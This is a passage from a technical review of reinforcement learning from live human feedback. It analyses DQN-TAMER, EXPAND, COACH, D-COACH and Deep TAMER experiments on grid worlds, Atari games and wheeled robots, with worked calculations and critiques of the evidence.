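alpha_q = 1, alpha_h = 1, epsilon = 0.3
E = empty buffer of experience

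for each time step:
    observe state s
    with probability epsilon, take a random action a
    otherwise take the a with the highest
        alpha_q * Q(s, a) + alpha_h * H(s, a)
    add s, a, the reward r and the next state to E

    alpha_h = 0.9999 * alpha_h
    epsilon = the larger of epsilon - 0.001 and 0.1

    update H as in Deep TAMER: at once after a new signal,
        and every b steps on stored signals
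    every b steps:
        update Q on a minibatch from E, as in DQN
```

The idea of adding predicted feedback to Q-values is older than DQN-TAMER. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining TAMER with reinforcement learning and later narrowed them to four. Poole and Lee identify DQN-TAMER's rule as one of these, action biasing, with deep networks in place of the linear model and a weight that fades over time. In Knox and Stone's tests on two simple control tasks, action biasing was among the methods that kept most of TAMER's fast start.

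Another of the four, reward shaping, adds the feedback signal to the programmed reward and trains a single network on the sum. The agent tries to collect as much future praise as possible, which can lead to the praise-seeking loops that VI-TAMER's agents fell into. DQN-TAMER avoids this because $\hat{H}$ predicts feedback for only the current action.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes DQN-TAMER's policy as a weighted average of two policies. The formula is slightly different because it adds the two networks' weighted values for each action. Suppose three actions have $\hat{Q} = (0.5, 0.4, 0)$ and $\hat{H} = (-0.5, 0.4, 0.7)$. The DQN rates the first action highest, and Deep TAMER the third, so an agent that followed one or the other at random would never take the second. With both weights at 1, the sums are 0, 0.8 and 0.7, so DQN-TAMER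 takes the second action, which both networks rate fairly well.

### How quickly the trainer's influence fades

After $n$ time steps, $\alpha_h$ is $0.9999^n$. It halves about every 6,900 steps and falls to 1 percent after about 46,000. Take a state with two actions, where $\hat{Q} = (0.10, 0.12)$ and $\hat{H} = (0.8, -0.5)$. The trainer clearly favours the first action, while the Q-values slightly favour the second. If neither network changes, the choice develops like this:

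| Time steps | $\alpha_h$ | Score of first action | Score of second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.38 |
| 6,900 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 23,000 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 46,000 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.115 |

The agent switches to the second action after about 41,700 steps, when $\alpha_h$ drops below 0.0154. This is right if the trainer was mistaken and the Q-values are accurate. But a difference of 0.02 could easily be an estimation error, in which case the agent abandons good advice.

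The schedule therefore has to match how fast $\hat{Q}$ learns. At Bowling's 20 time steps a second, $\alpha_h$ would halve in about 6 minutes and reach 1 percent in 38. A DQN needs tens of millions of frames to play Atari games well, so its Q-values would still be poor by then, and the agent would lose most of what its trainer had taught it. The decay factor would have to be about 0.99999977 for $\alpha_h$ to reach 1 percent only after 20 million steps.

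The human-guided phase gives $\hat{Q}$ a better start than random play would, because the DQN can learn from any stored experience and a guided agent reaches rewards more often. But the agent has little experience of the actions that the trainer discouraged, so some of their Q-values will be too high. As $\alpha_h$ shrinks, the agent will try those actions, get poor rewards and correct the values, so its performance may dip before it recovers. An alternative is to lower $\alpha_h$ only once the DQN, tested alone, plays as well as the combined agent.

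### The maze and the taxi

Arakawa and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds. They ran each condition 30 times, three times from each of ten sets of starting conditions. In both grid worlds, a program simulated the human trainer.

The maze is an 8 by 8 grid with walls. The agent starts at a distance of 5 from the goal and moves north, east, south or west. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every other step. In one version, the agent observes its own coordinates. In a harder version, it observes only the eight squares around it, so it can't distinguish two places with the same surroundings, even if the best move differs.

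In the taxi task, the agent has to pick up a passenger at one of four places on a 5 by 5 grid and drop them off at another. It earns 20 points for a correct drop-off, loses 10 for a pickup or drop-off in the wrong place and loses 1 per step. Its input is its coordinates and whether the passenger is on board.

None of these agents received pixels as input. The maze with coordinates has at most 64 positions and four actions, so a table of 256 numbers could hold all of $\hat{H}$. The taxi agent can observe only 50 situations. Both networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units, and neither needed an encoder.

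The simulated trainer computes the Manhattan distance to the goal, which is the number of squares across plus the number of squares up or down. It gives "good" for a move that shortens this distance and "bad" for anything else. In the taxi task, it measures the distance to the passenger before the pickup and to the destination afterwards. It also drops some feedback at random, delays the rest and, in some experiments, stops giving feedback after 30 episodes.

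A signal has a 30 percent chance of arriving in the same time step, a 60 percent chance of arriving one step late and a 10 percent chance of arriving two steps late. The agent does not know these probabilities and treats all three delays as equally likely. This tests only whether the method tolerates a mildly wrong guess about the delays, because the agent's window always includes the action that the trainer meant.

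Arakawa and colleagues compared four learners:

| Method | Learns from | Result in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Programmed reward | The baseline |
| DQN with reward shaping | The sum of reward and feedback | Better than DQN without delay, about level with it when signals came late |
| Deep TAMER | Feedback | Particularly poor with infrequent feedback; stagnated when feedback stopped |
| DQN-TAMER | Both, in separate networks | Best overall, and kept improving after feedback stopped |

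Reward shaping works less well with delayed feedback because it attaches each signal to the step in which the signal arrives. With these delays, that is the right step only 30 percent of the time. DQN-TAMER also performed best in the taxi task when feedback stopped after 30 episodes.

The workshop version of *DQN-TAMER* shows results for one of the hardest combinations of conditions, in which the agent sees only neighbouring squares, the trainer judges only 20 percent of the steps, and the feedback arrives late and stops after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER still did better than DQN and Deep TAMER.

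The comparison with Deep TAMER favors DQN-TAMER, which also receives the programmed reward. Reward shaping is the only other method tested that gets the same information, and it has no way to handle delayed feedback. Arakawa and colleagues did not test deep-network versions of Knox and Stone's other combination methods, so the experiments do not show that action biasing is the best way to use both signals. They also reported trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme runs and can hide occasional bad failures.

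The runs were also probably too short to test the shift from the trainer's advice to the environment's reward. The learning curve in the workshop version covers fewer than about 200 episodes, with episode rewards between −1 and 1. An agent that averaged 0.5 would take about 51 steps per episode, or 10,200 steps in 200 episodes, and $\alpha_h$ would still be 0.36 at the end. Even for an agent that averaged −1, $\alpha_h$ would end at 0.018. DQN-TAMER was still using its trainer's advice when it led on that curve, so the curve does not show how well it would do without that advice.

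The trainer's influence depends as much on the size of the programmed reward as on the weights. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent is five open squares from the goal. In the maze, a step towards the goal is worth only about 0.04 more than a step away, while the trainer's signals for the two can differ by 2. The trainer's signals then outweigh the Q-values until $\alpha_h$ falls to about 0.02, after some 39,000 steps. In the taxi task, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a correct drop-off gives 20, the same choice changes the Q-value by about 2.3. Accurate Q-values would outweigh the trainer's signals from the start, unless the DQN clips its rewards to between −1 and 1, as many versions do.

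### What the simulated trainer leaves out

Poole and Lee object that feedback based on Manhattan distance may not match the feedback people give. People praise more than they blame, judge actions against the agent's current behaviour and change their standards over time, none of which the program does.

A bias towards praise would probably hurt reward shaping more than DQN-TAMER. In the simulation, a step towards the goal earns +1 and a step back earns −1, so pacing back and forth gains nothing. If a person praised steps towards the goal but often overlooked steps back, an agent that adds up praise would gain reward by pacing. DQN-TAMER would only have less data on one action. The simulated maze may therefore have made reward shaping look better than it would with human feedback.

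Changes in the trainer's standards are a bigger risk for DQN-TAMER, which replays old signals as Deep TAMER does. Once the trainer has left, no new signals arrive to correct the outdated ones. The programmed reward can correct the agent's behavior, but only once $\alpha_h$ is small enough for the Q-values to outweigh the predicted human reward.

The program also drops signals at random, whereas the Deep COACH trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved. If a maze trainer did the same, most of her signals would be about an untrained agent's mistakes, and $\hat{H}$ would be trained on little feedback about the later, better routes.

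In one respect the program is a worse trainer than a person, who would see a wall and praise a detour around it. The program measures the distance to the goal exactly but ignores walls. Suppose the goal is due north and a wall blocks the way north from both the agent's square and the square to its east. Every move from the agent's square earns "bad", because none brings it closer. If it steps east anyway, the only move from there that earns "good" is the step back west. The agent can get caught between the two squares until a random action or a high enough Q-value takes it further east.

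Simulation made 30 runs per condition practical, and it let Arakawa and colleagues change the delay or frequency of feedback while keeping everything else the same. That is a good way to find out which imperfections in feedback break an algorithm, but it cannot show how much a person's feedback would help. The only human trainer in the paper taught the car robot.

### DQN-TAMER on game screens

In the workshop version, Arakawa and colleagues left high-dimensional tasks to future work. Guan, Verma and colleagues ran DQN-TAMER on images in *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2020), as a baseline for their method, EXPAND. Their agents saw the four most recent screens in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers in total. All the methods used the convolutional network from the 2015 DQN paper, with three convolutional layers and one fully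 connected layer.

In EXPAND, the trainer gives yes-or-no feedback and also draws boxes around the parts of the picture that matter, such as the ball and paddles in the table-tennis game Pong. A program blurs everything outside the boxes in five ways, and the network learns to judge the action the same way in all five versions. This produces several training examples from each piece of feedback and teaches the network to ignore the background.

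EXPAND also has no separate $\hat{H}$. It changes the Q-values directly, treating "good" as a claim that the action is the best one available. If the network prefers another action $a^*$, the loss for a "good" action $a$ is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a^*) - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

If the trainer presses "bad" for the action that the network currently prefers, the loss is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) - \Big(\max_{a' \neq a}\hat{Q}(s,a') - 0.05\Big)$$

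which pushes that action at least 0.05 below the best alternative. With Q-values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a "bad" for the first action gives a loss of 0.15. Because the feedback ends up in the Q-values themselves, EXPAND has no trainer's weight to fade out.

Trainers gave this feedback on replays, not live. After every fourth episode, the system showed the latest one in a window like a video player, where the trainer could pause, step through single frames and change the speed. Each signal applied to the frames shown between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier. A trainer who can pause has less trouble with delays and missed actions, two of the problems DQN-TAMER was built to handle.

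Guan and colleagues used five tasks. In Pixel Taxi, a grid world shown as an image, the agent has to find the right passenger among coloured dots that move to new places each episode. The others are the Atari games Pong, Asterix, the driving game Enduro and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, which gives hardly any reward early on. They limited episodes of the last two games to 1,000 steps.

People gave the feedback for Asterix, Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps and received around 10,000 feedback signals, which took a trainer about an hour. That is almost three signals a second, so the count is probably of labelled frames rather than key presses.

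EXPAND's final scores on Asterix and Enduro were more than 30 percent higher than DQN-TAMER's. In Montezuma's Revenge, EXPAND solved the room 15 times on average over the whole run, about twice as often as DQN-TAMER. A DQN with prioritised replay, which learned only from the game's score, never solved the room and did worse than both on the other tasks. DQN-TAMER had learned something useful from images, but it was far from mastering the room. If every episode lasted the full 1,000 steps, it succeeded in roughly 7 of 100 attempts.

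For Pixel Taxi and Pong, a program gave the feedback, based on an agent that had already learned the task. An earlier workshop paper with the same title, by Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020), also tested EXPAND without the boxes, using only "good" and "bad". The time steps needed for a similarly good policy, averaged over five runs, were approximately:

| Task | EXPAND | EXPAND without boxes | DQN-TAMER |
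|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Taxi | 130,000 | 170,000 | 180,000 |
| Pong | 150,000 | more than 250,000 | 230,000 |

Without the boxes, EXPAND was slightly faster than DQN-TAMER on Pixel Taxi and slower on Pong. EXPAND's advantage therefore came from the boxes, and it made little difference whether the yes-or-no feedback went into a separate network or straight into the Q-values. In the later paper, EXPAND needed 130,000 steps for Pixel Taxi, compared with more than 200,000 for DQN-TAMER, and 140,000 for Pong, compared with more than 250,000.

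Guan and colleagues also reported that EXPAND needed fewer feedback signals. In the workshop paper, DQN-TAMER received over 40,000 signals on Pixel Taxi and over 55,000 on Pong, while EXPAND received about 30,000 and just under 40,000. Each figure is close to a quarter of the time steps, as it would be if the program labelled every step of every fourth episode. If so, the signal counts follow from the step counts and are not separate evidence that EXPAND uses feedback better.

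The totals are also far more than a live trainer gives. At the Bowling trainers' rate of about a thousand signals in 15 minutes, 50,000 signals would take more than 12 hours. A program that already contains a trained agent is useful only for comparing methods, since anyone who has that agent has no need to train another.

The results may understate what DQN-TAMER can do with images. If Guan and colleagues kept the original decay factor of 0.9999, $\alpha_h$ fell to 1 percent before the halfway point of a 100,000-step run. The trainer would have kept labeling episodes with almost no effect on the agent. A slower decay would be an obvious thing to try.

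In a revised version of the paper, Guan and colleagues used a program as the trainer for all five tasks and described a separate user study with three graduate students. The results with people on Asterix, Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge are therefore the best available sign that DQN-TAMER can learn from human feedback on images, although some averages come from as few as three runs. An experiment with live feedback would have to keep the game running while the trainer decides, as Warnell and colleagues did in Bowling. It could also give DQN-TAMER a pretrained encoder like Deep TAMER's.

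## Which mobile robots were trained in minutes, and what did they see?

Trainers have used live human reward to teach wheeled robots simple navigation behaviours, some in under two minutes, but not from raw images. One robot received two numbers from a motion-capture system, and another received hand-designed colour features. The robots that learned quickly from their own camera images had trainers who corrected their actions instead of only rewarding them.

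### Nexi and the moving object

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied TAMER to Nexi, a robot that rolls on two powered wheels. Infrared cameras in the room tracked the robot and an object that the trainer moved around the floor. A program used this tracking to compute the object's distance and angle relative to the robot. TAMER received only these two numbers, although Nexi had other sensors.

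At each time step, Nexi turned left, turned right, moved forward or stayed still. A turn lasted 2.5 seconds and the other actions 1.5 seconds. Knox and colleagues made the steps this long because the robot took a moment to start moving after each change of action. With shorter steps, the trainer might have praised a turn that the program had already finished.

The predicted-feedback function averaged the feedback an action had received in the most similar earlier situations. With 25 stored examples, it used the closest five. It also gave less weight to less similar examples, so that a few early "bad" signals would not make the robot avoid an action in every situation.

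Knox taught Nexi five behaviours himself, using a presentation remote with a +1 and a −1 button:

| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Drive up to the object and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Stop about 2 feet from it | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn its back to it | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is close in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
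| Magnetic control | Move away when the object is behind it | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The whole session includes time when Knox had switched learning off. Nexi could have taken at most about 190 time steps in 4.7 minutes, so learning the toy tantrum took very little data.

The table leaves out the sessions that failed. After Knox had taught "go to", several attempts at other behaviours failed, most often because he had moved the object out of the cameras' range without noticing. The program kept using the object's last known position, while Knox judged the robot's actions by the object's actual position. An alarm that sounded when the cameras lost the object solved this, and the other four behaviours then succeeded one after another. By then Knox also had half a day more practice and a better training strategy, so "go to" was not necessarily the hardest behaviour.

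Knox and colleagues published videos and maps of the feedback that the program predicted around the robot, but they did not score the finished behaviours or count how often Nexi performed them correctly. The training times therefore show how long Knox trained until he was satisfied.

### A TurtleBot that looked for pink and orange

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used its own camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose whether to drive forward, drive backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. Its tasks involved a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

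The learning program never received the camera picture itself. MacGlashan and colleagues first reduced each picture to the two colours that mattered and added up how much of each colour appeared in every square of an 8 by 8 grid. They then passed each sum $x$ through three functions:

$$T_i(x) = \min\Big(\frac{x}{\phi_i},\,1\Big)$$

The three values of $\phi_i$ turn the size of a coloured patch into a rough measure of distance. If they were 10, 40 and 160, a distant ball with a sum of 20 would give 1, 0.5 and 0.125, while a nearby ball with a sum of 160 would give 1 for all three. Finally, the program kept only the highest value in each of seven overlapping strips of the grid. If the strips ran from top to bottom, their values would show how far left or right the object was.

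That makes 2 colours × 3 functions × 7 strips, or 42 numbers per picture. Each of the five actions had one weight for each number plus one extra, so the policy had 5 × 43 = 215 weights to learn, compared with up to 4,053 in Deep COACH. The programmers had already specified which colours to look for and how to judge distance, so the trainer only had to teach the robot how to respond to them. MacGlashan and colleagues wrote that they planned to learn the features along with the policy in future work.

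A co-author trained all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time for checking that it worked:

- In push–pull, the robot approached the ball when it was far away and backed off when it was near.
- In hide, it backed away from a near ball and turned away from a distant one.
- In ball following, it drove to the ball.
- In alternate, it went back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
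- In cylinder navigation, it drove to the cylinder.

A robot that makes 30 decisions a second goes through about 3,600 time steps in two minutes, many more than in Nexi's whole toy-tantrum session. However, consecutive images are nearly the same.

For the last two behaviours, the trainer used methods from animal training. To teach cylinder navigation, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally gave a reward of +4. COACH kept a separate eligibility trace for this large reward, with a decay of 0.9999 per time step instead of 0.95. The credit an action receives from an ordinary +1 halves with about every 0.45 seconds between the action and the reward, while credit from a +4 takes almost four minutes to halve. The single +4 could therefore reinforce the whole approach to the cylinder, and afterwards the robot went there without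 the ball.

### How one "good" made TAMER forget

MacGlashan and colleagues trained the same robot with TAMER for comparison. It learned push–pull, hide and ball following but failed to learn the other two. It also tended to forget, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback after teaching something new. In the alternate task, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and drifted off course.

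TAMER failed with the lure because a reward at the cylinder could not reach the actions that led there. Its credit window covered only actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the signal, about 18 time steps. MacGlashan and colleagues expected this result. Cylinder navigation therefore tested a feature of COACH that TAMER lacked.

They designed a separate demonstration to explain the forgetting. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball alone and rewarded it for staying with many quick presses, which TAMER summed into one large signal. The trainer then showed it the cylinder alone and rewarded it for driving forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. After the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

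The single press had pulled TAMER's inflated prediction for staying down below its prediction for driving forward, a problem that COACH does not have.

The flaw appears only when the signals vary in size, and it probably also depends on the model used for $\hat{H}$. On the TurtleBot, TAMER used a small set of weights that every new signal could change. On Nexi, it averaged stored examples, so one weak "good" among several strong ones would have lowered the prediction only a little. Knox and colleagues reported no such forgetting there.

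The comparison has the same weakness as the Nexi study. MacGlashan and colleagues describe their results as qualitative and did not report repeated runs or success rates. The trainer was a co-author who knew what each algorithm expected, so the two-minute figure is a good demonstration of what an expert can do but little evidence of what a newcomer could do.

### A car that watched its trainer's face

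In *DQN-TAMER*, a small GoPiGo3 robot car learned to navigate a physical maze. A camera pointed at the trainer, and a neural network sorted her facial expression into one of eight categories. Happiness counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1.

The camera therefore supplied the feedback, not a view of the maze. Arakawa and colleagues do not say what the car sensed. Their networks had no image-processing layers, so the car's input was probably as small as those in the simulated mazes.

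The expression network misread about 15 percent of the faces, turning praise into blame or the reverse. If each signal had an independent 15 percent chance of flipping, the average feedback for a good action would fall from 1 to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and the average for a bad action would rise from −1 to −0.7. The agent could still learn which action was better, but it would need more signals.

Real errors in reading faces are harder to handle. If the network classifies a person's resting face as contempt, the robot will get negative feedback for everything it does while she concentrates. People also smile at things that go wrong.

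Arakawa and colleagues present a video as evidence that the car learned, but they report no training time, number of attempts or comparison with a car trained without facial expressions. Because DQN-TAMER also learns from a programmed reward, the video cannot show how much the expressions helped.

### Corrections from the trainer, pixels from the camera

D-COACH trained a real robot, a Duckiebot, on raw camera images. The Duckiebot is a small vehicle that drives around a model road. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* describes two tasks, driving anywhere on the road and staying in the right lane. The policy set the speed and steering from the image, using an encoder pretrained as part of an autoencoder. Each attempt ended when the robot left the permitted area or after 30 seconds, and the score was the share of the track it covered.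 Scores rose quickly in both tasks, but D-COACH was not compared with another method on the real robot.

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, then removed the separate pretraining and trained the encoder during the live session, on the same images that the trainer's corrections referred to. An experienced trainer taught a Duckiebot to drive from scratch in six minutes, using greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. A robot arm using images from an overhead camera learned to push and to reach for an object within 20 minutes.

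In a simulated version of the driving task, agents that learned only from corrections took about five times as long to reach 95 percent of their final performance as agents that also learned to reconstruct the images. Deep TAMER and Deep COACH could in principle also learn to reconstruct images while learning from human feedback, instead of freezing their encoders beforehand.

These trainers, however, told the robot which way to change its action, for example "more" or "less" steering, rather than giving reward. If the policy sets the steering to 0.1 and the trainer asks for less, D-COACH subtracts a fixed amount, here 1, and trains the network towards −0.9. If the trainer had only said "bad", the robot would know that 0.1 was wrong but would have to try other values to find out whether to steer more or less.

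A correction therefore carries more information than a reward, but to give one, the trainer has to know which direction is better. That is easy for someone watching a car drift off the road. In Bowling, by contrast, a trainer can reward a strike without knowing which release point produced it. The Duckiebot trained in six minutes is evidence that live human feedback can train a robot on raw images, but we can infer little from it about how long training with reward alone would take.

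### Did Deep TAMER train a robot?

Some readers may have got the impression that Deep TAMER had trained a physical robot. The US Army Research Laboratory, where Warnell worked, announced the method in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots* (Conant, 2018). In the same month, Machine Design's *Good Robot! Bad Robot! The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning* described how a "robot algorithm" had beaten its human operator at bowling. The bowling took place in an Atari game. According to the article, the researchers hoped to move within two years to simulations that better represented real-world uses.

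Warnell later co-wrote *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), which did use live reward on a real robot, a four-wheeled Jackal. The Jackal already had ordinary navigation software, and it learned only which of five groups of settings, such as top speed and distance from obstacles, the software should use at each moment. Its inputs were 720 distances from a laser scanner and the direction of the goal.

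One of the authors followed the robot for about 30 minutes and pressed a button when it did badly. The program recorded "good" twice a second whenever he wasn't pressing it, whereas TAMER treats a lack of feedback as no information. Half an hour at that rate would produce up to 3,600 labels, most of them automatic.

Wang and colleagues then timed the robot on an obstacle course, five times with each method, and repeated the test on a course it had not seen:

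| Method | Training course (seconds) | New course (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 143.1 ± 20.0 | 150.5 ± 24.0 |
| Settings chosen by similarity to earlier situations | 79.8 ± 8.1 | 86.4 ± 1.1 |
| Settings chosen by predicted feedback | 75.2 ± 4.1 | 83.9 ± 4.6 |

Most of the gain came from having several groups of settings, four of which an earlier method had learned from people who took over the controls. Choosing among them by predicted feedback saved another 4.6 seconds on the first course and 2.5 on the second, which five runs cannot reliably distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues found that their method usually failed to learn unless it started with a reasonably good set of options.

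*Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), a robot-arm study, suggests that raw images are only part of the difficulty. A neural-network version of TAMER received the positions of the objects instead of images, but it never completed any of three household tasks, such as sweeping a toy into a dustpan. The trainer had to judge every small movement of the arm. A second program learned all three tasks from the same number of signals because the trainer judged whole skills, such as picking up the broom at a certain point, before the arm carried them out. A skill takes around 100 small movements, so 300 signals about single movements cover only about three skills.

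Other real robots have learned from people over longer periods or with training in simulation. For *CueLearner* (2025), the researchers gave 500 directional corrections in under 40 minutes, but the policy trained in simulation before it ran on a real ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023), 40 people gave a TurtleBot 453 comparisons over eight hours, in addition to about ten demonstrations. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), a robot with an arm learned to pick up and place objects from 64 by 64 colour images. One person supplied 130 labels, and the robot trained for around 30 hours.

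The robot that came closest to learning from live reward and its own raw images was also an arm. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a physical robot learned complex manipulation tasks from a single camera's images in less than an hour. Its trainers both judged and corrected its behaviour, so it is unclear how well it would have learned from their judgements alone.

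## Do these methods learn from less data than deep reinforcement learning?

In Bowling, Deep TAMER learned from thousands of times fewer time steps than deep reinforcement-learning programs, which learn from the game's points. Its agents also scored higher than those programs in 2017, but later programs have scored higher still. The Deep COACH paper made no such comparison. Live human reward also takes up a trainer's time, which learning from points does not.

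### The claim for Bowling

Warnell and colleagues ran two programs that learn from the game's points. Double DQN is a DQN that corrects a tendency to overestimate Q-values, and A3C trains one policy on 16 copies of the game at once. Neither learned a useful policy in 15 minutes, but such programs usually train for days, so Warnell and colleagues also cited published scores. Even after 50 to 100 million time steps, programs of this kind had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270, compared with about 180 for Deep TAMER.

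The bottom of that range is about what random play earns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives 35.2 points for random play, 41.2 for DQN, 62.3 for Double DQN, about 69 for a tuned version and 146.5 for a human player. DQN's gain over random play was thus 5 percent of the human player's gain. *SLM Lab* (2019), a comparison of standard programs, puts random play at 24 points, probably because its games began differently. The published programs had learned very little about bowling, so the claim about scores was correct in 2017.

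Warnell and colleagues also beat the best earlier method for Bowling, which uses recordings of a person playing. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained a network on these recordings before it played at all. One part of the loss requires the Q-value of the demonstrated action $a_E$ to exceed every other Q-value by a margin:

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

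The margin $l$ is zero for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for every other action. If the demonstrated action has a Q-value of 1.0 and the best alternative has 0.5, the loss is 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the demonstrated action's Q-value is 0.8 higher than the best alternative's. After this phase, the program plays the game itself and learns from the points, but it keeps the recordings in its replay buffer permanently.

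For Bowling, one person played five games and scored between 89 and 149. The program, which learned from recordings of those games and from the game score, reached 97.0 points. The same kind of program without recordings reached 71.0, and a network that only copied the person reached 92.6. Learning from the game score for up to 200 million steps added only 4.4 points to copying. The programs' scores are averages over four runs, each taken from its best stretch of 3 million steps, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

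Warnell and colleagues concluded that human reward has an advantage over demonstrations when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge. Hester and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their demonstrator could bowl 149, but the network that copied the demonstrator scored near the bottom of the demonstrator's range. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may rely on information the network does not receive. Part of the gap between 97 and 180 may therefore come from poor copying, which a more skilled demonstrator would not fix.

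### Steps, signals and minutes

A session's 18,000 time steps are about 1/2,800 of 50 million and 1/5,600 of 100 million. Warnell and colleagues wrote that their method needs "just a few thousand time steps", but their sessions were longer. They may have meant the steps the agents needed to become good. The average agent outperformed its trainers after about 7 minutes, or 8,400 steps.

The difference is smaller when measured in signals instead of steps. A session has room for at most nine games, in which the game would award points at most 90 times. The trainers gave between 720 and 1,000 signals in that time, roughly ten times as many. In 50 million steps, a deep reinforcement learning program plays about 25,000 games and receives points up to 250,000 times, about 250 times as many signals as in a training session. Part of the saving in steps comes from the trainer giving signals more often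 than the game awards points. The rest has to come from the information in each signal, since the trainer responds within seconds and already knows what good bowling looks like.

The order reverses when the methods are ranked by human time. A program that learns from points needs none once someone has written the scoring rule, and Atari games already have one. Hester and colleagues' demonstrator recorded 9,991 steps, which is about 11 minutes of play if each step covered four frames of a game running at 60 frames a second. A Deep TAMER trainer spent 15 minutes training the program, or almost half an hour including a practice session and two games she played herself, which probably took about 4 minutes.

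| Bowling agent | Time steps of play | Input from a person | Minutes of a person's time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | 18,000, plus pretraining | About 1,000 signals | 15, or about 29 with preparation | About 180 |
| Copying a person | 9,991 | 9,991 demonstrated actions | About 11 | 92.6 |
| Demonstrations, then points | Up to 200 million | 9,991 demonstrated actions | About 11 | 97.0 |
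| Points only | Up to 200 million | None | 0 | 71.0 |

The copying network is the most informative comparison in this table because it used about as much human time as a Deep TAMER session and fewer steps. Deep TAMER's score was nearly twice as high. Different laboratories measured the two scores in different ways, but a gap of almost 90 points is probably too large for those differences to explain.

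### What the comparison leaves out

Deep TAMER's 18,000 steps do not include the unreported number of screens used to train its encoder. If Warnell and colleagues used 10,000, as in the Minecraft experiments, the total would be 28,000 steps, or about 1/1,800 of 50 million. If they used a million, it would be about 1/50. Deep TAMER would use less data in either case, but the size of its advantage can't be determined without the missing number.

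The pretraining screens need no trainer, so they are easy to collect wherever a simulator exists. But using a simulator to train the encoder slightly weakens Warnell and colleagues' argument that their agent learns from a person without one. Their claim is true of the live session.

The methods also draw on different knowledge. A trainer already knows that the pins are the target and that a ball thrown from the wrong place will miss them, while Double DQN and A3C have to learn from the score that the pins matter. Live human reward is a way to transfer the trainer's knowledge to an agent, so using it is fair, but the step count then reflects both that knowledge and the quality of the algorithm.

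Warnell and colleagues plotted scores against elapsed time. The Deep TAMER agent ran at only 20 steps a second so that a person could follow the game, while programs that learn from points can run as fast as the computer allows. They don't report how many steps Double DQN and A3C completed in 15 minutes. If each of A3C's 16 copies had run at only 20 steps a second, they would have completed 288,000 steps in total, 16 times as many as Deep TAMER. So the two programs probably failed despite having more data. But 15 minutes is an arbitrary limit for programs that can run unattended overnight.

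The limit matters more for a physical robot, which cannot run faster than real time. At 20 steps a second, 50 million steps would take 29 days without a break and 100 million would take 58 days, so fifteen minutes of a trainer's attention would save a great deal of time. Deep TAMER also needs little computing power, and Warnell and colleagues say a consumer laptop is enough.

### Why Bowling is hard to learn from points

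Bowling is close to a worst case for programs that learn from points. The points are late and rare, and they may also lose most of their information before they reach the learner. Hester and colleagues point out that DQN clips every reward to 1 so that games with very different scores can share the same settings. In Bowling, a turn worth 1 point then gives the same reward as a turn worth 30. An agent that hits at least one pin in each turn already collects nearly all the clipped reward it can get, so it gains little by aiming better.

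Clipping could penalise strikes, because the game awards the points for a strike together with those for the next turn. After clipping, this combined reward counts as 1, whereas two mediocre turns count as 2. Hester and colleagues avoided clipping by using the logarithm of 1 plus the reward, which turns 1 point into 0.7 and 30 points into 3.4. Their program without demonstrations still reached only 71 points, so clipping cannot fully explain the low scores.

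More data does not help a program with this difficulty. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), an agent that combined several improvements to DQN scored 29.6 points on Bowling after 10 million frames, 30.0 after 50 million, and 29.9 after both 100 million and 200 million. A program that had settled on one harmless throw would show the same lack of improvement.

Bowling is one of only four games, out of 42 Atari games tested by Hester and colleagues, in which copying a person beat learning from points. The others were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. In Breakout, the program that copied a person scored 3.5 points, while the one that learned from points scored 275. In Pong, the copying program lost nearly every rally, while the other usually won. If Warnell and colleagues had picked a game at random, a fully trained DQN would have been much harder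 to beat.

Human input gives an early advantage in many more games than it gives a lasting one. Over the first million steps, the program with demonstrations did better than the one without in 41 of the 42 games, and the one without needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In most games, live human reward can probably offer only a head start like this. Bowling is one of the few games in which ordinary programs did not catch up for years.

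### What later programs score

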